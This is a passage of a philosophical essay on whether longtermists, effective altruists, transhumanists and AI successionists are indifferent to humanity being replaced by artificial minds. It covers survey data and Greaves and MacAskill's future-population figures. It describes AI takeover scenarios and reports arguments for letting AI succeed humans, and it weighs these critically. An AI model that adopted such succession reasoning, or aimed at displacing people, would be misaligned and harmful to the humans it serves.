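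Her view also doesn't imply that Ruth has made a mistake. Panickssery says it would be odd to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own. Ruth lacks the preference for her own species, which is a fault if loyalty to the species is like a father's love for his children, but not if it is like support for a football team. But a father's duties are to particular children who exist and depend on him. Ruth is loyal to the people who exist now, and the humans whom the slow replacement leaves out will never exist, so she can't let them down as an unloving father lets down his children.

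Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial ones like these, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably eventually favour extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason. If he is right, a generation that felt as Ruth does would have much less reason to prolong the species than one that still cared about continuing it.

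Mogensen asks how good the future would be from no particular individual's perspective. Panickssery could accept any answer, including that the slow replacement makes the world no worse, and still oppose the replacement. An impartial argument can therefore show at most that indifference is permissible, not that everyone ought to be indifferent.

### What people think about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how the public thinks about these losses. In a US sample of 183 people, 78% said human extinction would be bad. In a version of Derek Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars, the researchers then asked other people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. People counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse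 than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. The percentages below cover only people who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, as most did in every group.

| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
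| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the distant future unless something draws their attention to it. The infertility version is most like the slow replacement, because nobody dies early. Fewer than half of either group found extinction uniquely bad in that version, and in the US the difference from the basic version was not statistically significant. But people who did not find extinction uniquely bad may still think it bad for the last 20% to become infertile, just less bad than for the first 80%.

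The utopia version had by far the largest effect, which suggests that people care about the quality of the future that extinction would prevent. The result doesn't show whether they care who lives in that future, because participants read that if everyone died, no humans would ever live again and all human knowledge and culture would be lost too. Successors could preserve that culture even if no humans survived.

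A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), produced similar results in two countries. The researchers asked people whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, July 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| China, February 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
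| US, March 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

More than a fifth of each group called extinction neither good nor bad, although successors were not part of the question. Taken literally, this answer goes further than Ruth's view, since she would consider an empty universe a disaster. When the researchers asked Americans why extinction would be bad, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Successors could carry on the progress, and the slow replacement would cause no such pain. On average, people still thought a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a painful one.

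Panickssery expects that most people would prefer AI not to replace humanity in the foreseeable future, and she is probably right. These surveys can't show whether people would object to the loss of humans as such, or to the deaths and loss of control they imagine would come with it. A survey could distinguish these objections only if it described something like the slow replacement.

### Extinction that wrongs nobody

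Several philosophers think voluntary extinction would wrong no one, even without successors. In "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), which Shiller finds convincing, James Lenman argues that it is not bad in itself for humanity to end sooner rather than later. The species will end at some point whatever we do, and he sees no impersonal reason why more generations would be better than fewer. He allows that each generation has its own reasons to want another to follow, because so much of what people care about depends on it.

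The fact that humanity will inevitably end can't settle the matter alone, since everyone dies eventually and it is still much worse to die at 20 than at 80. Mogensen considers a related argument, that preventing extinction at one time might achieve little because the same cause would probably strike again soon. He compares this to a young woman who steps in front of a bus and is killed. If she had survived that day, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later, but that hardly makes her death a small loss. Lenman could answer that a person has an interest in living longer, while a species has no interests apart from those of its members. In the slow replacement, all the members live full lives.

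In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible reasons extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who never exist can't reject anything and civilisation is not a person.

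By this standard, the slow replacement is wrong only if it badly distresses people. A woman who longs for great-grandchildren could be miserable as the schools around her close, but she is free to have a large family, and she probably could not reasonably insist that her neighbours have one too.

This conclusion is about wrongness, so it leaves open whether something valuable has been lost. Finneron-Burns allows that we can care about our own kind. A person could accept her argument and still deeply regret the slow replacement without blaming anyone for it.

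### Whether the equating claim applies to Torres

Torres's view of extinction is much closer to Ruth's than to Panickssery's. In Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction*, Torres says that thinking about a universe without us brings grief at the loss of a "little gem in the infinite darkness of space", and of laughter, friendship, love, poetry and music. Being extinct would be "incredibly sad". The thought then brings horror at how much suffering the future will almost certainly contain, all of which extinction would prevent. Torres can understand taking "a smidgen of comfort" from that, but calls killing everyone "an unspeakable evil".

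The essay supports the second feeling with Bernard Williams's remark that if we had an adequate idea of the world's suffering, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could". Williams made the remark in "The Human Prejudice" as an objection to ethical theories that ask us to imitate an impartial observer who takes in all suffering. Like Williams, Torres rejects annihilating the planet, but Torres keeps the sentiment expressed in the remark.

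This makes the equating claim awkward for Torres, who accepts a no-further-loss view with some qualifications. On this view, there is nothing bad about the slow replacement, since it involves no suffering or early deaths. But someone who sees nothing bad in the end of the species seems to be indifferent to human survival in just the sense the equating claim is about. If such indifference is morally equivalent to advocating extinction, then apparently so is the view Torres leans towards.

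Torres could answer that the sadness makes a difference, because people who would be sad to see humanity go are not indifferent. That is a fair answer about final extinction, where there are no successors, but successors could have laughter, friendship, love, poetry and music. If the loss of those things is what makes the universe without us sad, the slow replacement avoids it. To distinguish this attitude from Ruth's, Torres would have to say that it matters that humans are the ones who have them, as Frick, Cohen and Panickssery might. Torres's partial sympathy for humanism is compatible with that, but it is a further-loss view, and Torres would have to rely on it much more heavily.

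Torres's best reply is that the slow replacement is unrealistic. The oldest person on record lived to 122, so even if nobody had another child, today's babies could keep the species going for about another century. Anyone who expects artificial minds to replace humans within a few decades must therefore expect billions of early deaths, unless everyone agrees to upload their minds, which Torres thinks would also kill them.

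Allowing more time doesn't make extinction by free choice much more likely. Torres puts the chance that most people will voluntarily stop having children at "approximately zero", and even that would not be enough. If 99% stopped but the remaining 83 million and their descendants had three children per couple, the population would grow by half in each generation and pass 8.3 billion again within twelve generations, or about 360 years. To end the species, somebody would have to persuade almost everyone in this minority, in every generation, not to have children, or stop them from having any, most obviously by coercion.

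On a no-further-loss view, all that killing is wrong, and Torres can condemn the coercion on ordinary moral grounds. Torres also considers a case in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals wipes out humanity, and finds that people with very different views of extinction partly agree about it. So Torres can consistently oppose every realistic plan for replacing humanity without believing that being extinct is bad.

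Ruth can do the same, though. She objects to the killing for the reasons Torres gives, and someone who cares about people also has good reason to object when a government forbids them to have children. If the deaths and the coercion are what make replacement wrong, then the equating claim is a fair charge against people like Hugo, who would accept both for the successors' sake. But indifference to the survival of the species is then no more a fault in Ruth than in Torres.

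## What longtermists and effective altruists are committed to

The people Torres accuses of indifference to human survival are mainly longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Several of them have explained in print what they mean by "human".

### Who counts as human

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the earliest definitions of an existential risk, as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a later passage in which Bostrom doubts that belonging to a particular biological species is what matters. He thinks it "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" if people altered themselves so much that they could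 no longer interbreed with us.

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", even non-biological ones. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis reports that Ord focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that he would include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. He also writes in the book that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming something beyond today's humanity, and that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" could mean giving up most of that potential.

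These definitions give different answers about whether humanity has survived once the last *Homo sapiens* has died.

| Who is left | Bostrom's wording: Earth-originating intelligent life | Greaves and MacAskill's wording: descendants of comparable moral status | Ord's wording: moral agents we gave rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious artificial minds that reason about right and wrong | Survived | Survived | Survived |
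| Clever, happy artificial minds that can't reason morally | Survived | Perhaps | Not survived |
| A clever species that evolved from some other animal | Survived | Not survived | Not survived |

Bostrom's wording may be broader than he intended, since he wrote in 2009 that a species that evolved after us and took our place would not strictly be part of humanity's future. All three definitions would probably include the artificial minds Ruth hopes for. Readers can't tell from any of them whether its author would object if those minds were the only ones left.

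### Parfit's comparison and the size of the future

Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone helps explain why longtermists care so much about extinction. Ord studied under Parfit and calls him his mentor, according to The New York Review of Books.

At today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill about 8.2 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill another 83 million. If only those deaths mattered, the difference between peace and the smaller war would be about a hundred times greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the larger war would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later.

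Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people might live in the future, based on work by Toby Newberry. The estimates depend on how far civilisation spreads and whether digital minds are possible.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, biological life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System, biological life | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
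| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way, biological life | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Even the smallest total, 100 trillion, is about 12,000 times the number of people the smaller war would kill. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. The number is so large because even a slim chance of an enormous future greatly raises the expected number. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

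These numbers make tiny reductions in risk look extremely valuable. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that chance by a hundredth, lowering the total risk by one in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, and with 10²⁴, as much as saving a trillion. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

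For simplicity, the calculation assumes the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. If w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the lifetime wellbeing of each being, the value of a world is w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, regardless of the beings' species.

Parfit's conclusion can reverse if artificial minds survive the war that kills every human and go on to have as many lives, just as good, as humans would have had. On the total view, the larger war then adds only 83 million deaths to the smaller war's toll, so the step from peace to the smaller war is again about a hundred times worse than the step from the smaller war to the larger one. Parfit's comparison therefore gives a total-view longtermist an overwhelming reason to prevent final extinction, but no comparable reason to prevent terminal extinction.

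If successors would get more wellbeing out of humans' resources, someone who accepts only the total view is committed to favouring replacement, rather than being indifferent as Ruth is. According to the table, Earth could support 10,000 times as many digital lives per century as biological ones. A century of digital life would contain about 12,000 times as many lives as there are people alive now, so even killing everyone could increase total wellbeing.

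### Whether the wording is misleading

Torres accuses pro-extinctionists of two "linguistic tricks" that let them claim to oppose human extinction. One is to define "humanity" so that it includes our posthuman descendants. The other is to warn about "human extinction" when they care only about final extinction. *Homo sapiens* could then die out next year without this counting as "human extinction", as long as posthumans replaced us. Torres thinks many outsiders agree with these warnings without realising this.

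"Trick" suggests an intention to deceive, and the definitions are poor evidence of that. Bostrom put his broad term in the definition itself, Ord explained his openly, and Greaves and MacAskill stated their definition before giving their estimates. But Greaves and MacAskill's definition is in a footnote, and people often see the phrase "human extinction" without it. Readers who take the phrase in its ordinary sense could fairly complain about the wording, even though it isn't a lie.

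The phrase is more misleading for some dangers than for others. If an asteroid or a virus killed everyone today, there would be no successors, so terminal and final extinction would happen together. A person who wants *Homo sapiens* to last and a person who cares only about future wellbeing can both fund asteroid detection without misunderstanding each other.

With AI, wanting humans to survive could conflict with wanting the most total wellbeing. Greaves and MacAskill describe a takeover in which a superintelligence eliminates humans or permanently suppresses them, and treat it as a catastrophe. They also point out that the superintelligence might settle the stars and create an enormous workforce of AIs. These AIs could have moral status, so it would matter how well their lives went. Someone who wants humans to survive will want to know whether the takeover would still be a catastrophe if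 the AIs were extremely happy. On the total view alone, that future would be very good overall, even though it began with a massacre.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so early extinction is in itself "at worst neutral". Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism by replying that work on AI is valuable even on many of these views, because there will be a large population either way and we can affect how good its lives are. But the population they have in mind may consist almost entirely of AIs, so their case for making AI safe doesn't have to be a case for keeping humans.

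Torres is right that longtermists should say so when they mean the human species specifically. But the complaint shows only that the broad definition hides a disagreement, not what any particular longtermist thinks about human survival.

### How longtermists reply

One reply is that Ord can count future moral agents as part of humanity and still love the humans who exist now, without intending to replace them. If a man leaves his house to "my children, including any I adopt", he is only specifying who would inherit. Nobody concludes that he intends to replace the children he has, or that he wouldn't care if they died.

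This works against the claim that longtermists want humans gone, but less well against the claim that their arguments give no reason to keep humans around. If the man's only stated reason for having children was that somebody should live in the house, we might wonder what else he valued about them. We might wonder the same about anyone whose paper defends human survival only by counting future lives, though they may have other reasons that they don't discuss.

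In his remark about transformation, Ord also objects to keeping humanity as it is *forever*. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long time considering what future it wants. That would let people choose later whether to change, which is different from having already decided that they should. But if they chose to transform everyone, *Homo sapiens* would still end, and under Ord's broad definition that wouldn't count as humanity's extinction.

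Critics sometimes treat what follows from one moral theory as the author's own view. Bostrom once wrote that for "standard utilitarians", reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". A writer can work out what utilitarians should do without being one, just as Greaves and MacAskill can assume the total view to simplify a calculation without endorsing it.

*Remarks about longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an Aeon essay by Torres, argues that Torres confuses longtermism with one brand of technological utopianism, though it concedes that some early and well-known longtermists arguably overemphasized that brand. Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, also grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but thinks newer versions of longtermism by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill avoid the same problems.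 But on human survival, the newer writers are not so different from Bostrom, since they also count non-human successors as human.

Longtermists can also say that they accept moral limits on how anyone may pursue a good future. Greaves and MacAskill's central comparison covers only benefits that people can bring about "without net near-future harm". This excludes plans that begin with a massacre, although the condition is part of a technical argument and they don't present it as a moral rule. The projects they recommend, such as tracking asteroids and strengthening health systems, don't require harming anyone.

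But some moral limits are hard to maintain when astronomical numbers of lives are at stake. Many people who think it is wrong to kill one person to save five would allow it to save a million. Suppose someone applies that ratio to future lives, and 10²⁴ of them depend on whether a good future comes about. Raising its chance by one in 10¹⁸ is then worth a million lives, so killing one person to do so would be permissible. Killing everyone alive would be permissible for an increase of about one in 120 million. A longtermist who wants to avoid this has to hold that no number of lives can justify killing, that future lives don't count towards the million, or that such tiny probabilities should be ignored.

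Greaves and MacAskill think their longtermist conclusions about value establish what people ought to do on any plausible moral theory, including non-consequentialist ones. Heikkinen disputes this in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (2022). Anti-aggregative views limit how far many people's small claims can add up to outweigh one person's large claim. A living person who would otherwise die today has a very strong claim to help, whereas longtermist action would at most slightly improve the prospects of a possible person in a million years.

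Floris (2026) argues that longtermists who believe in rights must hold that distant future people have rights now, but weaker ones than people alive today. That view is incompatible with strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions, but it fits a more moderate version. If Floris is right, a moderate longtermist can refuse to sacrifice living people for future people while still holding that future people matter. But it wouldn't follow from these rights that a world with humans is better than one where humans have freely died out.

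Moral uncertainty gives longtermists, like Ruth, a more direct reason to preserve the human species. MacAskill and Ord have written a book with Krister Bykvist on how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. By the figures in the table, a digital civilisation in the Milky Way that left Earth to humans would forgo 10¹⁴ of 10³⁴ lives per century, or one in 10²⁰. Anyone who doubts the total view even slightly should be willing to give that up.

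The strongest-sounding reply is that longtermists spend their money on preventing catastrophes that could kill everyone. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was the only major foundation with a key focus on risks from superintelligence, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them. It would be strange to call longtermists indifferent to everyone's death when they were almost alone in trying to prevent it.

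Longtermists could still reasonably be called indifferent to the survival of the species. Ruth would fund the same work to prevent extinction, because she cares about living people and because nobody can build the successors she hopes for if everyone is dead. Even Paul, who wants artificial minds to flourish without humans, might pay to deflect asteroids until those minds existed. We would learn more from what longtermists recommended if safe, happy successors were ready and wanted the land humans live on.

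### From survival to the quality of the future

Longtermists have recently shifted some of their attention away from survival. In August 2025, MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought released the essay series *Better Futures*, with two of the essays co-written by Fin Moorhouse. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* says that people who want to improve the future have tended to focus on making sure we survive, but that more may be at stake in how good the future is.

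Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "Flourishing", the value of the future if we avoid them. Multiplying the two gives the future's expected value as a share of the best feasible future. As an example, MacAskill uses 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views.

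| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where we are now | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| The best feasible future if we survive | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing all the risk adds 2 percentage points, while making the future as good as possible adds 72. Improving the future slightly, from 10% to 12.5%, does as much good as removing all the risk. MacAskill still says only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable, because he thinks improving the future is probably harder.

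In *Supplement* (2026), written with Philip Trammell, MacAskill adds that a world that needs rescuing is probably doing badly in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If you learn that a catastrophe would have happened without your help, there is a 95% chance that you live in the badly run world. Although the people in the future you saved are just as glad to be alive, its expected value falls from 10% to 1.9%.

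The formula leaves out people alive today because it counts only what happens after 2100. If every catastrophe included in the 20% risk would kill everyone alive today, removing that risk would save 1.66 billion lives in expectation, but the 2 percentage points don't include any of those lives. MacAskill doesn't deny that they matter. Forethought says that the series doesn't require consequentialism, and that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. Anyone who used only the formula to divide a budget would ignore those obligations.

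The *Supplement* also uses "survival" in a way that supports Torres's complaint about language. It measures value by the difference that "Earth-originating intelligent life" makes to the universe. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would therefore leave a significant chance of "survival", because another species might evolve intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that some other animal would eventually develop civilisation. His examples of neglected work on flourishing also include getting misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future "even if it kills us all".

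This doesn't amount to indifference, because someone can try to salvage something from a takeover while doing everything possible to prevent it. Similarly, a doctor who arranges for a dying patient's organs to go to other people still wants the patient to live. But few people would guess that a world where every human had died of a virus could count as "survival", so longtermists who want the public's trust should call it something else.

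Other parts of the series are more favorable to human survival. MacAskill warns against committing now to one vision of the ideal future. He aims instead for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and many possible futures still open. Since extinction can't be reversed, this aim gives even longtermists who see no value in human survival itself a reason not to end the species for now.

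Some effective altruists have found the series persuasive. *The case for trying to make good futures better* says that the series "pretty dramatically changed my mind" and now puts extra work on flourishing ahead of extra work on existential risk. The Effective Altruism Forum highlighted the essays for a week in April 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). If this shift continues, who flourishes will matter more, because Ruth and somebody who loves the human species would usually agree on what "prevent everyone's death" means but may disagree on what "make the future as good as possible" means.

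### Effective altruists who are not longtermists

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists have no particular interest in the far future. They buy bednets or try to reduce the suffering of animals on factory farms. Ord worked on global poverty before he wrote about extinction. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members had pledged over $1.5 billion to highly effective charities when Andy Fitch interviewed him about *The Precipice*.

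Someone who pays for bednets because children are dying of malaria has taken no position on whether artificial minds could replace humans. She probably believes that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child in Oxford, which means she shouldn't favour people because of where they live. She can believe this without accepting that a child who exists could be exchanged for a happier being who doesn't. To reach that conclusion, she would also need something like the total view, which many donors have never considered.

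An effective altruist can work on AI risk without being a longtermist. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, the money saves 83,000 of them on average, at about $12,000 each. Saving a life with bednets costs roughly $4,000, a third as much. But Greaves and MacAskill say experts tend to put the risk higher, at 1–10%. At 1%, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, saving a living person through AI safety costs about $1,200, less than with bednets. A donor could therefore choose AI safety over malaria purely for the sake of people who already exist.

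### What each version implies

If successors exist and will flourish, and humans can disappear without anyone dying early, what a person who cares about the future should prefer depends on which other moral claims they accept.

| What the person believes | What it implies about keeping humans |
|---|---|
| Only total wellbeing matters, and successors would get more of it from humans' resources | Replacement |
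| Only total wellbeing matters, and it would be the same with or without humans | Indifference |
| Total wellbeing decides which outcome is better, but nobody may kill or coerce people to increase it | The same ranking as above, but with no right to force replacement on anyone |
| We should make people's lives good, but have no reason to create good lives | Indifference, if nobody minds the species ending |
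| Humanity also has value for its own sake | Survival, unless keeping humans requires too great a sacrifice |
| We should help people and animals alive now as effectively as possible | Nothing about the distant future of the species |

A person who holds the belief in the first row shares Paul's preference, but for a different reason and only as long as the successors would do more with the resources. A longtermist could hold any of the first five beliefs. Greaves and MacAskill's simplified calculation fits the first two rows, but they present the total view as an assumption and argue that their case holds without it. MacAskill's remarks about obligations to living people are incompatible with judging actions by the total alone, but they don't show whether he would regret the end of the species. Ord's definition doesn't show which row he belongs in.

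Some longtermists might prefer final extinction, which Ruth would consider a disaster. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper notes that people who think the long-term future will contain more bad than good might regard an early extinction as "the lesser evil". Someone who thinks this isn't indifferent to extinction, but needn't advocate it. They might still oppose killing anyone and work to make the future less bad.

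Almost all longtermists will say they oppose human extinction, so asking them about it won't distinguish these views. A more useful question would be whether humans should keep the Earth even if successors could fit 10,000 times as many happy lives on it. A longtermist who says yes accepts that something besides total wellbeing should decide the matter.

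## What transhumanists and advocates of AI succession are committed to

Longtermists rarely say what should happen to *Homo sapiens* once good successors exist. Transhumanists, who think people should be free or encouraged to go beyond human biological limits, discuss this more openly. So do AI successionists, who regard artificial minds as humanity's rightful heirs. But most people know these views only from short quotations, and someone who says machines will replace us may welcome that, dread it or merely predict it.

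Press coverage can blur the difference between indifference to human survival and advocating extinction. In an essay for the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price described "cheerful apocalyptics", technologists who aren't troubled that AI might push humanity aside. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports on the essay and describes some of these people as "pretty okay" with humans being subjugated, replaced or wiped out. Accepting these outcomes is alarming, but it is different from hoping for them, which is the attitude described in the headline.

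### People who welcome replacement

The British philosopher Nick Land seems to want a world without humans. Mind Matters (2026) quotes an account in which his vision that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" is joyous and people can contribute only by getting out of the way. He cares about an inhuman kind of knowledge, not about making human lives better. Land would presumably be as disappointed as Paul if humans thrived beside the machines.

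Hans Moravec, who offered to help bring about the end of the human race, describes it in gentler terms. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a passage in which he calls future machines our "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". In his 1999 book *Robot*, he hoped they would give humanity a comfortable retirement, but he thought we should bow out once we had nothing left to contribute.

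Comparing machines to children gives us good reason to wish them well, but little reason to accept human extinction. Parents leave the world to their children because they are going to die anyway, and having one child doesn't oblige them to have no more. Humanity doesn't grow old as a person does, so it could create mind children and keep having human children too.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events and interviews about what he calls a worthy successor, an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended his symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and experience bliss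 that we can't imagine, we should let it.

Humans could create successors without dying out, though. To conclude that humans should disappear, Faggella would need a further premise, such as Shiller's claim that artificial minds would make better use of limited resources. Even when Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life", he objects only to a future that never gets beyond humans, and that objection wouldn't apply if successors lived beside us.

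The phrase "worthy successor" can also cover quite different hopes. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, Faggella asks guests how to define and create such a successor. The title of his interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the answer as a wiser civilisation helped by AI, which could include many humans. Faggella appears to welcome replacement, but only by something that deserves to take over. He would presumably regard a machine that killed everyone to make paperclips as a disaster.

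Larry Page is probably the most famous successionist, yet nearly everything the public knows about his view comes from other people. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark summarised Page's side of an argument as the view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres quotes those words as Page's own.

The other main account comes from Elon Musk, who fell out with Page at Musk's birthday party in 2015. He told the story again in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) abridges in Chinese. Musk remembers saying they had to make sure humans still existed in the future, not just machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk decided that the man who controlled most of the world's AI talent didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, and founded OpenAI as a counterweight.

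If Musk remembers this correctly, Page sounds indifferent. Someone who thinks it is speciesist to favour humans should also think it speciesist to want humans in particular gone, as Paul does. But Musk was Page's business rival, and the story explains why he founded a competitor. We also can't tell from Musk's account or Tegmark's summary what Page would want if humans could easily survive alongside digital minds.

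### People who think it will happen anyway

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from trial and error. Torres quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable". Sutton explained why in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people disagree about how to run the world.
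2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

If all four steps are right, humans will end up sidelined, but not necessarily extinct. The argument therefore supports a forecast of succession only in a weaker sense than the one Torres fears. The first step is also less decisive than it looks. Countries have never agreed on how to run the world, but all of them ratified the treaty that phased out the gases destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence is far more tempting than those gases were, so an agreement would be harder to reach, but not impossible.

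Besides making a forecast, Sutton compares AIs to children, whom we guide but don't control for ever. He told Patel that people can choose whether to be proud of them as offspring or horrified by them as strangers. Price argues, in passages of his essay reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that value judgements lie behind many such forecasts, including a distaste for the human body and a version of "might makes right". It is fair to suspect this of anyone who sounds pleased with a grim forecast. But in his fourth step Sutton claims only that the mighty will win, and a person could believe that with deep regret.

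Other people treat inevitability as a reason to hurry. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. But even if a technology is bound to arrive, its timing can matter a great deal. If superintelligence came in 2050 instead of 2030, people would have twenty more years to learn how to make it safe. They would also wait twenty years longer for any cures it might discover, while about 60 million people died each year. Even if superintelligence is inevitable, deciding whether to hurry requires weighing the extra time for safety against the delay in cures.

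Effective accelerationism, the movement for building superintelligence as fast as possible, comes closest to declaring indifference to human survival. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes the movement's website, which disclaimed any "affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Having no affinity for humans is different from wanting them gone, which the movement once denied in its newsletter.

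Verdon bases the movement on a theory from physics. On his reading, matter is exponentially more likely to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. He wants to help this process along. But the fact that something tends to happen doesn't mean anyone should want it to. People build dykes, for example, because rivers tend to flood. The theory also doesn't require humans to disappear, as long as the total amount of energy captured keeps growing.

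### People who would accept it on conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to bring about godlike superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. He doesn't believe anyone faces this choice. He expects a superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone and create nothing worth having.

Yudkowsky isn't indifferent to human survival, because calling its loss a sacrifice implies that he values it. Yet he would apparently accept a trade that Ruth might refuse, since it would involve killing billions of people unless everybody volunteered. Someone who would miss humanity can therefore be more dangerous to living people than someone who wouldn't, depending on what each thinks is permissible.

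Scott Alexander sets out more detailed conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?* (January 2024), which tells two stories about AI taking over the galaxy. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and makes paperclips. In the optimistic one, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, and some merge into cyborgs. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy, have their own art, philosophy and political squabbles, and remember humans fondly. Most humans either stay on Earth or die out, "maybe because sexbots were more fun than real relationships".

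Alexander hopes that people who welcome succession have thought about whether the successors would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. He would be most willing to accept replacement if the AIs didn't impose it by force. He says that AIs he would be comfortable handing the future to won't appear by default.

Torres regards Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. The best evidence for this in the post is the casual "either", which makes it sound as though it hardly matters whether humans stay on Earth or die out. But Alexander hasn't made up his mind. He offers the story as one that could persuade him to side with Page, and then admits to a "residual core of resistance" that remains even if everything goes as well as possible. He concludes, "Maybe the future should be human, and maybe it shouldn't."

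An AI company researcher whom Samuel met after the symposium asked for much less. He was fine with humans not surviving, because the AIs were trained on human text and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he told her, "I'm okay with it." But nobody thinks the Sumerians live on because we have their texts. If being trained on human text were enough, even the paperclip machine might qualify as our heir, though the researcher may have had more than that in mind.

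### People who expect humans to stay

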